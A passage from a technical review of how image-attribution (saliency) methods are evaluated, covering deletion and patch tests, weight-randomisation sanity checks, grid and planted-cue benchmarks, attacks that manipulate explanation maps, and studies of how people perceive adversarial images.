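ROAD still gives smooth maps better scores. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with it, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels, but it fills a large hole with a featureless patch, which again looks unlike a photograph and shows where the hole was. Rong and colleagues developed the test on CIFAR-10 and Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, so they did not measure how well it works on ImageNet.

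### Training the classifier to accept deletions

Hesse and colleagues adapt the classifier once, before using any map, so that its training includes images with missing patches. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 square patches and continue training the classifier for 30 passes through the data, blanking out one random patch in half of the photographs. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the category or the attribution method, the blank patch carries no information about the category, and the same adapted classifier can be used to test every method.

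The test removes one patch at a time. For each of the 50,000 validation photographs, it records how far the logit falls when each of the 16 patches is missing. It then ranks the patches by these drops and compares that ranking with their ranking by the credit they receive in the map. The score is the average rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

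Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods. On a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of uniform random noise scored highest, at only 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and RISE 0.131. BagNet, whose maps show exactly what each small patch contributes, scored 0.797. A sound test should give BagNet a high score, so this is some evidence that the test works. However, BagNet is less accurate than the ResNet-50, at 68.4% compared with 76.9% after the extra training.

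The test divides a 224-pixel-wide picture into 16 patches, each 56 pixels wide, so it cannot show whether a map is right about anything smaller. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well. Like occlusion, the test removes one patch at a time, so it also misses evidence that appears more than once in the picture, such as a second dog.

The adapted classifier also differs somewhat from the original. The extra training raised accuracy on photographs without their most damaging patch from 41.9% to 54.0%, so the network became better at classifying images without evidence it had relied on. Hesse and colleagues found that the change was modest by other measures. The Grad-CAM maps of the original and adapted ResNet-50 differed by 0.047 on average, while those of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, an older type of network, differed by 0.193.

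### How far the tests agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues compared several tests that do not retrain the classifier. Rong and colleagues describe the agreement between these tests as "alarmingly low", and later results on ImageNet give little reason to revise that view. Hesse and colleagues ran several tests on a ResNet-50, in all of which a higher score is better. The first column below comes from a version of deletion, the second from removing single patches without adapting the classifier, and the third from their own test. Only the rankings, not the scores themselves, can be compared between the first column and the other two.

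| Method | Gradual deletion | Single patch, original classifier | Single patch, adapted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

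Across all the methods, the two single-patch tests have a rank correlation of 0.89, so adapting the classifier changes the ranking only slightly, though Grad-CAM no longer ranks first. The rankings differ more between removing one patch and removing many. SmoothGrad-Squared improves greatly on plain Integrated Gradients in gradual deletion, as it did in ROAR, but does much worse in the single-patch tests.

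Part of the difference concerns negative credit, which marks pixels that count against the category. Taking absolute values moves these pixels towards the top of the ranking, which helps Integrated Gradients in gradual deletion but hurts it in the single-patch tests. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every deletion step, the signed version did better than the absolute one in gradual deletion too. A map describes the classifier's behaviour near the original photograph, and its signs may no longer hold once most of the picture is gone.

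The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement might not be desirable because, for example, one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Calling one method "more faithful" than another means little without naming the test.

### Noise baselines against generative models

Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods to find out why recent versions of Integrated Gradients that use generative models score so well. They applied nine metrics to photographs from ImageNet, a pet dataset and a flower dataset, using a ResNet-50 and a transformer as classifiers on each. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, one from each category.

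Five of the metrics test faithfulness: deletion, insertion and three measures of how closely credits match changes in the output. Another three test whether the highest credits fall on the object, and the last tests whether the map changes when the method explains a different category.

Their own method averages Integrated Gradients over several random-noise baselines. With 16 baselines, it ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The table shows each main variant's scores and the number of steps at which it computes a gradient.

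| Version of Integrated Gradients | Steps | Deletion, all six settings | Insertion, all six settings | Deletion, ImageNet ResNet-50 | Insertion, ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 100 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| Path from a diffusion model | about 100 | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| Path from a flow model | 100 | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.067 | 0.149 |
| One noise baseline | 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.064 | 0.163 |
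| One noise baseline, 16 random paths | 1,600 | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.047 | 0.225 |
| 16 noise baselines | 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.040 | 0.271 |

The generative methods first run their model backwards to turn the photograph into noise, then use that noise as the baseline and follow the model's curved path back to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger took this apart one piece at a time, with 48 statistical comparisons for each generative model at each stage:

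1. *Straightening the path.* They kept the baseline but replaced the curve with a straight line. For the diffusion model, this improved 33 comparisons and worsened 3. For the flow model, which works on a related principle, it improved 10 and worsened 13.
2. *Shuffling the baselines.* They gave each photograph the baseline of another one. If a tailored baseline helped, scores should have dropped. Instead, deletion improved for both models in all six settings.
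3. *Removing the generative model.* A single baseline of plain random noise beat the full generative methods in 63 of 96 comparisons and lost in 5.

The generative models thus seem to have helped mainly by replacing the black baseline with noise, which a program can draw without any model.

The overall winner used 16 times as many steps as most of its rivals, so its margin needs more caution, and it is fairer to compare the generative methods with the single noise baseline. The variant with 16 random paths used the same number of steps as the winner but had a worse average on all nine metrics, which suggests that averaging over baselines uses computation better than averaging over paths. The comparison also left out plain Grad-CAM and RISE, both of which scored far above Integrated Gradients in the gradual deletion test of Hesse and colleagues.

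Kavak and Wachinger fill removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, and say that this avoids the problem of unfamiliar pictures. Hooker and colleagues' experiment contradicts this, since accuracy fell to 0.5% with the same fill. The fill may also favour the noise baseline, which won Kavak and Wachinger's comparison. The noise varies around mid-grey, which is close to ImageNet's average colour, so it resembles the fill more than a black baseline does. This resemblance is unlikely to fully explain the result, because a noise baseline also did better in Hesse and colleagues' test, where the blank patches exactly matched the baseline it beat.

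Individual metrics still conflict. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, came last on deletion and third on insertion for the ImageNet ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation came first for the same network on two of the three metrics that measure whether credit falls on the object. Yet its maps hardly changed when it explained a different category, and the credit it assigned had almost no correlation with changes in the output. It tends to highlight objects whether or not they affect the classifier's output, which gives it high plausibility but low faithfulness.

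### Methods trained on the score

If deletion and insertion define a good map, a program can search for maps that score well on them. Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network to produce such maps for a transformer classifier on ImageNet, using a single pass per photograph. Ranking gives each pixel exactly one position and has no useful gradient, so during training they replaced it with a soft version in which each region can partly occupy several ranks at once.

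They warn that training on individual pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier, because looking for the pixels whose replacement lowers the probability fastest is close to an adversarial attack. To prevent this, they rank square regions during training, vary the squares' size and position at random, and penalise isolated bright spots.

The comparison with other methods uses all 50,000 validation photographs and averages each score over black, grey and blurred fills. The "fading" column comes from a different test. That test multiplies the photograph by its map, which darkens areas where the map's values are low, and then measures how much of its score the classifier loses.

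| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Loss after fading | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
| Trained network | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| Trained network, refined for each photograph | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

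TIS hides different sets of patches from the transformer and does not train on the metrics. MDA searches for the best-scoring order separately for each photograph. MDA does fairly well on deletion and insertion but comes second to last on fading. One reason may be that fading depends on the size of the credits, while deletion and insertion depend only on their order.

For a method trained on deletion, a low deletion score mainly shows that the training worked. It also shows that replacing the highest-ranked regions with the chosen fill lowers the probability quickly, which may be exactly what some users want to know. It is not independent evidence that the map reflects how the classifier normally reaches its answer, or that the map would help anyone using it. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics are only proxies and depend on the fill. They report that their network also does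 well on other tests, including ROAD. These results are useful support, although ROAD also removes pixels in order of rank and so shares some of deletion's biases.

When a method trains on the metric, its good score may still come from something else. DiffIG, a generative method from 2026, steers its paths with a network trained to predict the gap between insertion and deletion, and its main result measures that same gap. Kavak and Wachinger point out that in DiffIG's own experiments, it kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off. Most of the gain appears to come from averaging over many paths. On a separate measure of how well credits match changes in the output, where zero means no relation, DiffIG scored −0.0025, and two rival methods did no better.

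## Experiments in which the right behaviour of an explanation is known

Deletion tests compare attribution methods without establishing what a correct map would look like. Researchers can determine part of this in advance by changing the classifier or the picture. If they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, its maps should change. If they disconnect one part of a picture from the output, the map should attribute nothing to that part.

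### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind. The team replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random values in 17 steps, starting at the layer that computes the logits and working back towards the input. After each step they made new saliency maps for the same photographs. By the last step the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not depend on what the network had learned in training.

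They compared each new map with the original using several measures. These included the rank correlation between the pixels' credits, computed with and without their plus and minus signs, and SSIM, which measures structural similarity by comparing small windows of two pictures.

| Method | Effect of random weights on its maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | The object's outline stays visible, but the signs no longer match |
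| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none, even with every weight random |

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both multiply a gradient by pixel values. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in both methods' maps, although the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. To find out why the shape remained, they multiplied a fixed picture by random numbers in place of a gradient, and the picture's structure dominated the result. Someone who views these maps without their signs could therefore mistake the picture's structure for an explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency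 maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified responded to random weights.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive attribution to most of the digit, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

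Guided backpropagation's maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a tiny network that applies one 3×3-pixel filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In an even area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is uniform, but at an edge the pattern changes and a line appears in the map. They suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks.

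### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of photographs can make a working method fail the check. Most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre. A random network still responds to edges and textures, so its map may highlight that object. If the trained classifier relies on the object, its correct map will highlight it too, and the two maps will agree.

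They therefore built a task in which the maps for a random network and a trained one ought to differ. Each picture combined two small ImageNet photographs in random positions, one from each of two groups of categories. The label was always the category of the photograph from the first group, so in a picture of an espresso and a baboon, the baboon was irrelevant. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

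Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights to some extent. However, the evidence consists of example maps without scores, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs a user still cannot tell from guided backpropagation's maps whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass their version.

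Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation test, which ranks explanation methods by how much their maps change under random weights, disagrees with tests that remove parts of the picture. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs and replaced the 30 regions of each that a method ranked highest with blurred copies. The classifier's score fell much faster with rankings from guided backpropagation than with those from the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. It also fell much faster with several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly on the randomisation test.

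One reason is that noise does well on the randomisation test. For two map windows A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two windows are unrelated, σ_AB is about zero and so is the whole expression. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

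A correct map may also stay similar when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the network respond to it. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of a VGG-16 above the twelfth and compared LRP maps of several photographs from before and after. The outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers holding it stood out both times, while the lake was assigned little relevance in either case.

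Large activations also tend to stay influential when the next layer has random weights. If two groups contain the same number of units, but the activations in one are at least ten times as large as those in the other, the stronger group usually contributes more. When its total contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

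In a ResNet, the signal can also bypass a randomised layer through a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output. When the team randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their old values, so an explanation map that changed completely would have been inaccurate.

These arguments are strongest for partial randomisation and much weaker as a defence of a map that stays the same when every weight is random. Binder and colleagues accept the basic principle, but recommend using the test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

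Researchers can read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new transformer and took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but random noise would also have produced low similarity.

### Scoring maps against boxes

A common way to score a map is to measure how much of its credit falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. This assumes the classifier uses nothing outside the box. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of its evidence for "tench" from the fish and 40% from the angler's hands. With a box around the fish, a perfectly faithful map scores 0.6, while a map that always outlines the most prominent object scores 1.

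The score therefore rewards plausibility, and more precise boxes around the fish, such as those from ReImageNet, would not correct this. This bias may explain why guided backpropagation did so well on localisation in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison despite its low faithfulness.

### Grids of photographs

The grid pointing game replaces the box with a whole photograph. Researchers join several photographs from different categories into one picture and ask for a map of one category. The score is

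L = positive credit inside that category's photograph / positive credit in the whole grid

With four photographs, a map that spreads credit evenly scores 0.25. Credit on hands counts as correct if they are in the same photograph as the tench, so a classifier's use of context no longer lowers the score.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used this game to test attribution methods on a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18. They chose validation photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and made 2,000 maps with each method. Grad-CAM did well, but the gradient-based methods did badly at the pixel level, placing positive credit outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it.

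Most of that advantage came from the choice of layer. Grad-CAM normally explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to the same layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. With a wide enough blur, Integrated Gradients on the VGG-11 beat Grad-CAM, even though it was still explaining the whole network. Blurring can help because it lets positive and negative credits cancel. Suppose the right photograph contains credits of +5 and −3, and a wrong one contains +5 and −5. The score counts only positive credit, so it is 5/10, or 0.5. If blurring merges the credits within each photograph, the totals are +2 and 0, and the score rises to 1.

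This differs from the effect of blurring on ROAR, where smooth maps gained from the shape of the holes they left, because the grid has no holes. But the best-performing blur was 257 pixels wide, wider than a single photograph, so the improved map could indicate the right photograph without showing which part of it mattered. Whether blurring helps also depends on the network. It did not help gradient × input on the ResNet-18, and it stopped helping on the VGG-11 when the team added batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside a network.

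### Regions that cannot matter

A low score in the grid game is hard to interpret when two photographs in the grid look alike. If they show two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may raise the classifier's output for the breed in the other, and an explanation that credits both dogs would then be correct.

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own output layer, so the other three cannot affect its score. They also put a second photograph of the same category in the opposite corner, where any credit an explanation assigns is wrong because that photograph cannot affect the score. This test is stricter than painting over a region, because the painted area can still give the network information.

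The gradient-based methods now scored almost perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed, because a pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output.

Grad-CAM assigned importance to both photographs of the category because it gives each learned pattern a single weight, regardless of where the pattern appears. This is harmless at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet, because the network averages each pattern over all positions before computing the logits. It causes errors when a network treats positions differently, as the modified one does.

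RISE did poorly in all the tests. Its random masks often reveal a relevant and an irrelevant region together, so RISE credits both. The scoring rule may exaggerate this weakness, because it counts the average probability that RISE gives to ignored pixels as positive credit unless someone subtracts it first.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends the work to deeper networks, including a VGG-19 and a ResNet-152, and reports the same trends. In its tests, LRP could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen settings. Using disconnected regions can reveal credit that is certainly wrong, but not whether a map divides credit correctly within the one photograph that affects the output.

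### Pasted objects and a planted cue

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a set of 100,000 images made by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene, both starting from ImageNet weights.

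Yang and Kim then confirmed that only the object classifier relied on the pasted objects. When the objects were removed, its accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene classifier's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give a pasted dog much more credit when explaining the object classifier than when explaining the scene classifier. Yang and Kim scored this difference because a method that gave every pixel zero credit would look good if scored on the scene classifier alone.

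Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the methods that make a map of a single picture. TCAV, which instead measures how a classifier responds to a concept such as "dog" across many pictures, did slightly better.

The same framework allowed them to plant a spurious cue. They put a dog into every training picture of a bamboo forest, and in further versions into every picture of other scene categories too. If only bamboo forests contain dogs, the dog gives the answer away. If every scene contains one, it is useless. Accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog shows how far each classifier came to depend on it:

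| Scene categories with a dog, out of 10 | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | 96% | 78% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% |

TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this dependence closely. The outputs of the other methods changed much less, and guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time. The experiment covers only one cue and one scene category, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods. Its advantage is that removing the dog measures the classifier's reliance on it without using any map.

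Yang and Kim also tested for false positives within a single classifier. The scene classifier usually became more confident when they removed the object, so an explanation should give the object less credit than the background it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did this most often.

For the last test, Yang and Kim used gradient descent to adjust a dog-like patch until adding it left all the logits nearly unchanged. In over 80% of pictures, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient still gave the region much more credit once the patch was added. Yang and Kim count this as an error, but they looked only at positive credit. A patch can leave the output unchanged because strong evidence for a category cancels strong evidence against it, and a correct map would then show large positive and negative credits.

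The rankings also differ between the tests. The plain gradient did well on both tests for false positives but showed little difference between the object and scene classifiers. Yang and Kim advise choosing a method by the property that matters for the task. They argue that a method that fails on simple pictures with pasted dogs will probably fail on real photographs too, though success on the simple pictures doesn't guarantee success on photographs.

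### Changing the map but not the answer

Adversarial attacks usually aim to change a classifier's answer, but attacks on explanations aim to change the explanation while keeping the answer the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) looked for small changes to a photograph that would do this by moving the highest credits to other pixels. They measured success by the number of top-ranked pixels shared by the old and new maps and by the rank correlation between the maps. Their attack worked on ImageNet photographs against both gradient maps and Integrated Gradients.

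In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose a target explanation map, such as one belonging to an unrelated picture. They then altered a photograph until its map resembled the target, while the classifier's output stayed almost the same.

Their explanation is that the classifier's score curves sharply. For a small change δ, the new gradient is approximately

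∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hδ

where H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. An attacker can choose a δ along which the score hardly changes but the slope changes a great deal. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 500x₂²

At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the credit. Raising x₂ to 0.01 increases the score by only 0.05, but the gradient becomes (1, 10) and x₂ gets 91% of the credit. Lowering x₁ by 0.05 then returns the score to exactly zero without changing the new map.

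Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a limit. Consider all the pictures that get the same score as the original. They form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If n is the gradient scaled to length one, λ is the surface's greatest curvature and d is the distance travelled along it, then

‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ λd

A flatter surface therefore leaves less room for manipulation. The team proposes replacing each ReLU, when computing the map, with a smooth function called softplus:

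softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus replaces the sharp corner of a ReLU at zero with a smooth curve. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a less curved surface and a more stable map. As with SmoothGrad, the map then explains a smoothed version of the classifier instead of the original.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered the network rather than the photographs. They continued training ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading maps, such as ones that highlight the edges of the picture. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the maps were also wrong on photographs not used in training. A supplier could use this method to hide a classifier's reliance on a particular feature from an auditor who looked only at maps. Covering the feature and checking whether the classifier's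 answers change could still reveal that reliance.

### Whether the fault lies in the map or the network

An unstable map can still be correct. In the example above, both gradients are right because the function responds differently at the two points, and a method that gave the same map for both would hide this difference. The error is to treat the gradient at one point as a description of what the classifier does nearby.

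Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the instability found by stability tests often comes from the network rather than the attribution method. When they added random noise of at most 0.05 per colour value to copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. There is no reason to expect the attribution map to stay the same when the network's prediction changes.

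One proposed test compares explanation maps only between pictures that the network treats as similar. The altered picture must get the same answer as the original, with a logit for that answer within a set distance of the original's, and must stay close to the original in the ℓ2 norm. A small generative network, trained separately for each original, produces these pictures. An explanation method's score is the average distance between its maps for the original and altered pictures, and lower is better.

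Kiourti and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On CIFAR-10, the networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. An older stability measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the better CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. The researchers take this as evidence that it measures a property of the methods themselves.

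A consistent ranking can still be wrong. A method that returned the same map for every picture would get a perfect score, and an edge detector would probably do well. In the reported results, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on a test of how closely credits match changes in the output. Integrated Gradients was less stable but did better on that test.

A network can also produce similar outputs for different reasons. The function f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at both (2, 3) and (3, 2), but its gradient is (3, 2) at the first point and (2, 3) at the second. The method should give different maps for these two points, yet the new measure would penalise it for doing so. The team also allowed the logit to change by up to 5, which can change the odds of a category about 150-fold if the other logits stay fixed. Their proposal removes one obvious source of confusion, but it does not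 completely separate the method's faults from the network's, and they did not test it on ImageNet.

### Gradients of adversarially trained classifiers

Gradient maps of adversarially trained classifiers look less speckled and more like the objects in the picture. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this resemblance to estimate robustness without running an attack. They extract the edges from a picture and from its gradient map, then measure how well the two match. They compared pairs of similar systems from a set of 38, which included ImageNet classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures. In about 84% of pairs, the system with the better match was also more robust under PGD, compared with 50% for guessing.

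This is good evidence that robust models' gradients follow the structure of the picture, but it does little to show that those gradients are better explanations. An edge detector matches the picture's edges perfectly without explaining the classifier's decision.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the explanations more directly. They kept only the top-ranked share k of each picture's pixels, trained a new network on the result and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the bottom-ranked share. Their score is the difference:

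DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k − accuracy with the bottom k

A random ranking scores about zero, and a negative score means the pixels with larger gradients are less useful. The tests covered four datasets, including a version of ImageNet with 80,000 photographs in ten broad categories. Adversarially trained networks had consistently positive scores, while ordinary networks sometimes scored very badly.

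For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet-1k, Hooker and colleagues' results imply a difference of only 0.8 points between the top and bottom tenths of the pixels when ranked by gradient. But as with ROAR, this score comes from retrained networks, which may rely on different pixels from the original classifier.

Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the part of each image that determines the label is known. Each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

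The team calls the first result feature leakage. When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient also marks the top, because other training pictures have their digit there. The team proves that this happens in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer. An ordinary network has learned to react to pen strokes in either half, so faint strokes over the meaningless pattern might well change its score. Even if the gradient is right about that sensitivity, it can mislead someone who wants to know where the evidence is in this picture.

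Adversarial training seems to make the answers to those two questions more similar. A network that has learned to ignore small changes should react less to faint strokes in the wrong place. If its score also curves less, its maps will be harder to manipulate. But these maps can't be relied on to explain an ordinary classifier, which may use different evidence, and replacing the ordinary classifier with the robust one usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

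The evidence for this benefit from experiments with planted features comes from handwritten digits. A stronger test would be to repeat Yang and Kim's dog experiment with adversarially trained networks. Removing the dog would show how much each network depends on it. A network would be better explained if its maps matched that dependence more closely, whether or not the maps looked like a dog.

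## Experiments with people who look at adversarial images

Robust accuracy counts every changed answer as an error by the classifier, which is fair only if people would still give the original answer. On CIFAR-10, they sometimes would not, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged more than a quarter of one classifier's failures under attack invalid for this reason. Since 2018, researchers have shown adversarial images to larger groups of people to test whether they still recognise the object and whether a change that misleads a network also biases people towards the same wrong answer. When the changes are small, people nearly always recognise the object, but their choices still shift slightly towards the wrong answer.

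### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people altered ImageNet photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then random high-contrast patterns for a fifth of a second. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect is easier to detect. Each person chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The attack altered each photograph to push ten ImageNet networks at once towards the other category in its pair. Some of these networks had an extra layer that imitated the eye by blurring the picture away from its centre. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual one on ImageNet, and the changes were visible.

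To test whether the extra errors arose only because the pattern had degraded the picture, the team also added the pattern upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its fit to the photograph. On two networks that the attack had not used, the upside-down patterns changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. The effect on people was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found that the upright patterns raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down ones.

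In a second control, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories, they picked the attack's target more than half the time. Poor image quality cannot explain this, because it would favour neither answer.

Elsayed and colleagues argue that the true category had not changed, since people with unlimited time generally still see the original object. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people the cat-or-dog task without a time limit. The participants made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the fitted pattern and 8.9% with the upside-down pattern. People still usually recognised the animal, but a gap remained, so a pattern this strong may hide some of the features that people need.

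### Small changes and unlimited time

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Under these conditions, people can answer almost any question about what a picture shows from the object itself. The researchers therefore put two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Because both versions show the same omelette, the object doesn't favor either answer, and even a faint influence from the attack can affect which one people choose.

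They ran three versions of the experiment, with about 390 people in each:

- *More or less like itself.* One copy of a cat photograph was more cat-like to the networks and the other less. People might prefer the first only because the attack had sharpened it.
- *Fitted or mirrored pattern.* One copy had a pattern aimed at a wrong category, and the other had the same pattern reversed left to right.
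- *Two targets.* The attack pushed the copies towards two different wrong categories, and the question alternated between them. A general preference for the cleaner picture would cancel out.

People leaned towards the attack's target in all three, and more so at larger budgets. In the last version, at 2/255, they followed the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used. If a share s of choices follows the attack and the rest are coin tosses, the expected result is

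s + (1 − s)/2

so 52% corresponds to s = 4% and 85.3% to s = 71%. The effect on people is real but tiny.

In a separate task, people classified single altered pictures and made few errors even at 16/255. This result is more directly relevant to robust accuracy. If an attack at 4/255 changes a classifier's answer from "dog" to "truck", people will almost certainly still see a dog, so the classifier has made a mistake.

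The evidence does not cover ImageNet's finer distinctions. Most people cannot name its 120 dog breeds, so Veerabadran and colleagues merged them into one category, and the other experiments also used broad, familiar categories. But an attack that turns "Norfolk terrier" into "Norwich terrier" lowers robust accuracy as much as one that turns it into "truck". The differences between two breeds are subtler than those between broad categories, so a small change to the image may obscure them more easily. Testing this would take trained judges like those in Shankar and colleagues' study.

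The shared bias is weak evidence that people and networks see alike, because the correlation across individual pictures between people's bias and that of a network not used to make the pictures was only 0.13 to 0.29. Convolutional networks and transformers both produced patterns that influenced people's choices, although only the design of convolutional networks is based on the visual system. When people compared the two kinds of pictures directly, they more often chose the transformers' pictures as closer to the target, and those patterns contained more edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle regularities in natural images, whatever the network's architecture.

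### Guessing the network's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) claimed a much stronger similarity between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online, told most of them that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers with no time limit. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently assigns to a category. For example, AlexNet classified an orange-yellow blob as a "bagel".

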